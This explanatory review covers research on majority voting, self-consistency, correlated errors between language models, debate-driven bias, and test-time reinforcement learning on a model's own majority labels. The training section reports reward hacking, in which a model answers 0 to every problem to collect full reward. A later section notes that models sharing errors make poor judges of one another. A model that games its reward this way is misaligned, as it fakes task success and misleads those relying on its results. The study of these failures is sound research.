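P(answer a) = Σ P(r, a), over every line of reasoning r that ends in a

Suppose a model has three valid ways to solve a problem, each with 15% probability and each giving the answer 18. One faulty solution has 25% probability and gives 26, and the remaining 30% is spread across many other answers. Greedy decoding could easily follow the faulty solution because it is the most probable single solution. If the model instead samples many solutions and takes a vote on their answers, 18 wins with about 45%.

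The table shows the percentage of correct answers from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights.

| Questions | One greedy solution | Vote over 40 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| AQuA, algebra | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 85.2 | 88.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 79.0 | 80.7 |

Voting helped most in mathematics. Weighting each solution's vote by its average probability per token made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K), because the averages were nearly equal.

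More samples bring the result closer to the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates sampling error, which comes from taking too few samples, from the error in the model's own majority. More samples reduce only the sampling error, and there is generally no way to tell how large the other error is without outside information.

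### Polling without a checker

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting on questions whose answers a program can't easily check. They asked five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion weights, each question 25 times at each of two temperatures. Every question had two possible answers. They used 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 from Com2Sense about whether an everyday scenario made sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set written by experts.

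They compared five voting rules. One was a plain majority, and another took the reply with the highest stated confidence. Two more weighted the votes, either by stated confidence or by how popular the model expected the answer to be. The fifth was the "surprisingly popular" rule, which compares actual votes with predicted ones. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single reply, even with the votes of all five models combined. These are the percentages of correct answers at temperature 1:

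| Model | BoolQ, single reply | BoolQ, majority | Humanity's Last Exam, single reply | Humanity's Last Exam, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 |

The models' majority answers were very stable. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed them in only 2.9% of cases.

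The study could easily have missed a small benefit. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about eight or nine points, so a gain like PaLM's 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA would be too small to detect. The prompts also asked for only "yes" or "no", whereas self-consistency counts the final answers of written-out solutions. With two options, wrong responses can't be spread across several answers, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this the most favourable case for polling.

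The forecasting questions don't settle much either. Single replies were right 49–53% of the time, which is what guessing would produce, so they probably contained little information for a vote to combine. The Com2Sense results are hard to explain. GPT-OSS 120B's single replies were right 65.0% of the time, but its majority answer was right only 41.2% of the time. If both figures are correct, then on the questions the majority got wrong, an average of at least 40% of the replies must have been right. Votes that close should often change sides in a new sample, yet the majority answer on Com2Sense changed with temperature in only 1.5% of cases. A scoring mistake may be responsible.

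The questions from Humanity's Last Exam have a different problem, because its developers kept questions that leading models had answered wrongly. Models that are all wrong on a yes-or-no question have all given the same answer, so this selection guarantees some agreement on errors. It can't explain all of the agreement, because if the earlier models had merely guessed badly, these five should have been right about half the time instead of 10–28%. The 35 questions show that models can share a strong preference for a wrong answer, but not how often they do so on ordinary questions.

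When a question has more than two options, models that all get it wrong don't necessarily choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 multiple-choice questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would give, to 100%.

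### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy designed the "surprisingly popular" rule for questions on which the majority may be wrong. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use Philadelphia to illustrate the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 80% of people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to say so. The other 20% know it isn't, but expect 80% to say it is. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%. "Yes" gets only 80% of the votes, while "no" gets 20% against a predicted 8%, so "no" wins.

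The rule works only if a minority know the answer and foresee the majority's mistake. Repeated replies from one model can't be expected to contain such a minority, since the same weights produce both the majority and the minority replies. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rule was right 8–29% of the time, about as often as single replies. The models predicted each other's votes fairly well, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

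The paper describes this result inconsistently. According to the main text, doing the opposite of the rule was right 80% of the time on Humanity's Last Exam, but according to an appendix, the rule greatly improved results there and made answers to BoolQ worse. The results for individual models don't support the appendix. On BoolQ, the rule scored between one point less and six points more than single replies. The 80% is also unremarkable, because when models usually get yes-or-no questions wrong, reversing almost any of their choices gives a high score. Reversing GPT-OSS 120B's plain majority vote would have been right 91% of the time.

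### Agreement about nothing

Models may agree because they know the same facts. To test whether they also agree without any facts to go on, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The highest kappa for any pair of models was about 0.35. If both models used the four letters equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they chose the same letter about 51% of the time. A shared preference for one letter can't explain this, since kappa already corrects for how often each model uses each letter. The models must have responded in similar ways to something in the strings, perhaps by both choosing B when the string contained a B.

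So shared knowledge doesn't fully explain why models agree. But other pairs agreed less, and the test doesn't show that the habits behind these choices also cause shared factual mistakes.

### Why voting works in mathematics

The researchers also sampled 200 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics. On MATH, the most common answer was wrong for 4–26% of the problems, depending on the model. In those cases, 65–87% of the wrong replies gave the same answer. That range overstates how concentrated mistakes usually are, because a wrong answer is more likely to be the most common one when mistakes are concentrated. On 53% of the MATH questions where several models erred, they gave the same wrong answer. Independent mistakes would be unlikely to coincide that often, because most of these problems have many possible wrong answers.

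Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that polling works in mathematics because a checker can remove the wrong answers. This can't explain how self-consistency, which uses no checker, raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own MATH results, the most common answer was right on 74–96% of the problems, which suggests that voting helps, even without a checker, whenever some individual solutions reach different wrong answers.

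A checker is useful when the right answer is in the minority. If each solution has a 10% chance of being right, 25 solutions have a 93% chance of including a right one, and a perfect checker would find it. Real checkers also accept some wrong solutions. If a checker accepts every right solution but also 5% of the wrong ones, only 69% of those it accepts are right (0.1 out of 0.145). Generating more solutions doesn't change that percentage, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that such errors cap accuracy no matter how much computing power is available.

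### Different models with the same mistakes

Polling different models should help more than polling one model repeatedly, if the models make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers published for 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

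Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with the same basic design. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so we would expect models to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random. The figures therefore show that errors aren't spread evenly across the wrong options, but they don't explain why.

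*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement between models with a score similar to kappa that accounts for their probabilities and accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options, and always give their chosen option a probability of 100%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 65% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). If they actually agree on 80%, the score is about 0.42, which is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653).

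Among 130 models, this similarity score rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where models might tend to make the same mistake, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

Shared errors also make one model a poor judge of another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will accept it. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

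A majority vote can fail to correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of this gap may arise because votes from weak and strong models counted equally. A user would need questions with known answers to find out which model was best.

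At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answers, or show that the group had knowledge a better voting rule could recover.

### Debate among models

In a debate, models see each other's answers and can revise their own over several rounds. Earlier research found that this can improve reasoning, but it can also spread a shared bias. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discuss which stocks to buy. In another test, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of replies, one from each model. At temperatures below 0.5, small initial biases towards American stocks, or towards replies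 from the judges' own model, grew into a consensus within one or two rounds, and portfolio returns and judging accuracy fell. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted these biases better.

Okawa explains this with a model from physics, which in its simplest form is

m(t + 1) = tanh[(J × m(t) + h)/T]

Here m is the group's average position, from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone for), J is how strongly the members conform, h is their initial bias, and T is the temperature. If a group starts evenly split, with J = 1 and a slight bias of h = 0.05, the share in favour at T = 0.5 rises to 55% after one round, 80% after three and 98% after six. At T = 2, it settles at about 52.5%. The theory predicts a sudden change in very large groups where J/T exceeds 1, and a more gradual one in small groups. Mixing different models in one group makes the change still more gradual and reduces the bias.

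The final consensus may therefore reflect the model more than the participants' starting positions. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each told to begin for, neutral or against, discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The groups usually came close to agreement, but a formula based on their initial opinions predicted the outcome only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing among the three positions. Groups that started in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to move towards supporting it. These were questions of opinion, so the study doesn't show whether debate makes factual answers less accurate.

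### Training a model to match its own majority

Developers can also use the vote to train a model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TTRL*, using a method called test-time reinforcement learning. They had a model write 64 solutions to each test problem. Instead of giving it the correct answers, they used the most common answer as the label and rewarded solutions that matched it.

This training often raised accuracy substantially. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and a Llama model's rose from 4.6% to 10.0%. On GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, any gains were small, and the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Some of the trained models were more accurate than their own majority vote had been before training, so they had done more than learn the original winning answers.

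Learning the winning answers would alone raise accuracy, but it would worsen calibration. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its top answer on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the top answer is right on 60 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its sampled replies are right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If training raises the probability of every top answer to 100%, accuracy rises to 60%, but the model now assigns 100% probability to 40 wrong answers.

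*Co-RL* (2026) proves that this kind of training strengthens whichever answer is ahead. For a single question with one right and one wrong answer, the probability p of the right answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) G(p)

where η is the learning rate and G is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A right answer that starts at 55% therefore grows, and one that starts at 45% shrinks. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the leading answer's probability approaches 1, even if the answer is wrong.

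Training on many questions at once can lead to worse failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science problems for 846 steps. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a problem about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. All its sampled replies to each problem said 0, so it received the full reward. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model gets a high reward without doing the task.

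Other papers have found the same early gains and later decline. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority answers at first did about as well as one trained on correct answers, but then began reward hacking. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that accuracy peaked early and then dropped sharply, particularly on harder questions. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), every method that relied on the model's own confidence or agreement eventually failed, regardless of the settings used.

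Whether training collapses may depend on what the mistaken votes have in common. If the wrong labels for different questions push the network's weights in unrelated directions, their effects can largely cancel out. A habit such as answering 0 is useful on every question, so its effects add up. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. Removing the part of the training signal shared across questions prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The paper also cites a finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more.

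The early gains are not fully understood either. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes when such training works as an open question. It notes that some gains may come from problems the model had already seen, or might have appeared even with meaningless rewards.

Some remedies add information from outside the model's vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check solutions, which can overturn a common wrong answer. *Co-RL* trains different models on each other's labels, so a model can learn the right answer to a question it usually gets wrong if its partner usually gets it right. This doesn't help when both models tend to make the same mistake.

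### Learning when to trust agreement

A program can also be trained on questions with known answers to combine the replies of several models. In one experiment, the program chose among replies from three open models, using features such as how similar the replies were and which model wrote each one. On small samples from four question sets, including TruthfulQA, its average accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than the best single model's and 8.1 points higher than a majority vote's. The known answers gave the program information that a plain vote lacks, such as which model tends to be right.

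Users without such a program can still use agreement to decide which answers to check. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* found that polling usually doesn't make answers more truthful, and it suggests treating agreement as a possible sign that a question needs more checking. On ordinary questions, though, disagreement is a better sign that an answer needs checking.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, then asked each question three more times. They dropped one disputed question and regraded several correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. The extra replies usually agreed more with right answers than with wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet.

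Suppose a system releases only the answers with the most support and abstains on the rest. Averaged over every possible cut-off, the error rate among released answers would be 4.6% for DeepSeek and 3.3% for Sonnet, compared with 9.1% and 8.1% for all their answers. Ranking the answers by stated confidence instead would lower the average to 0.9% for both models. These figures are rough because the two models made only 17 errors between them. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra replies repeated the mistake, so a system that abstained only when replies disagreed would have released those six wrong answers.
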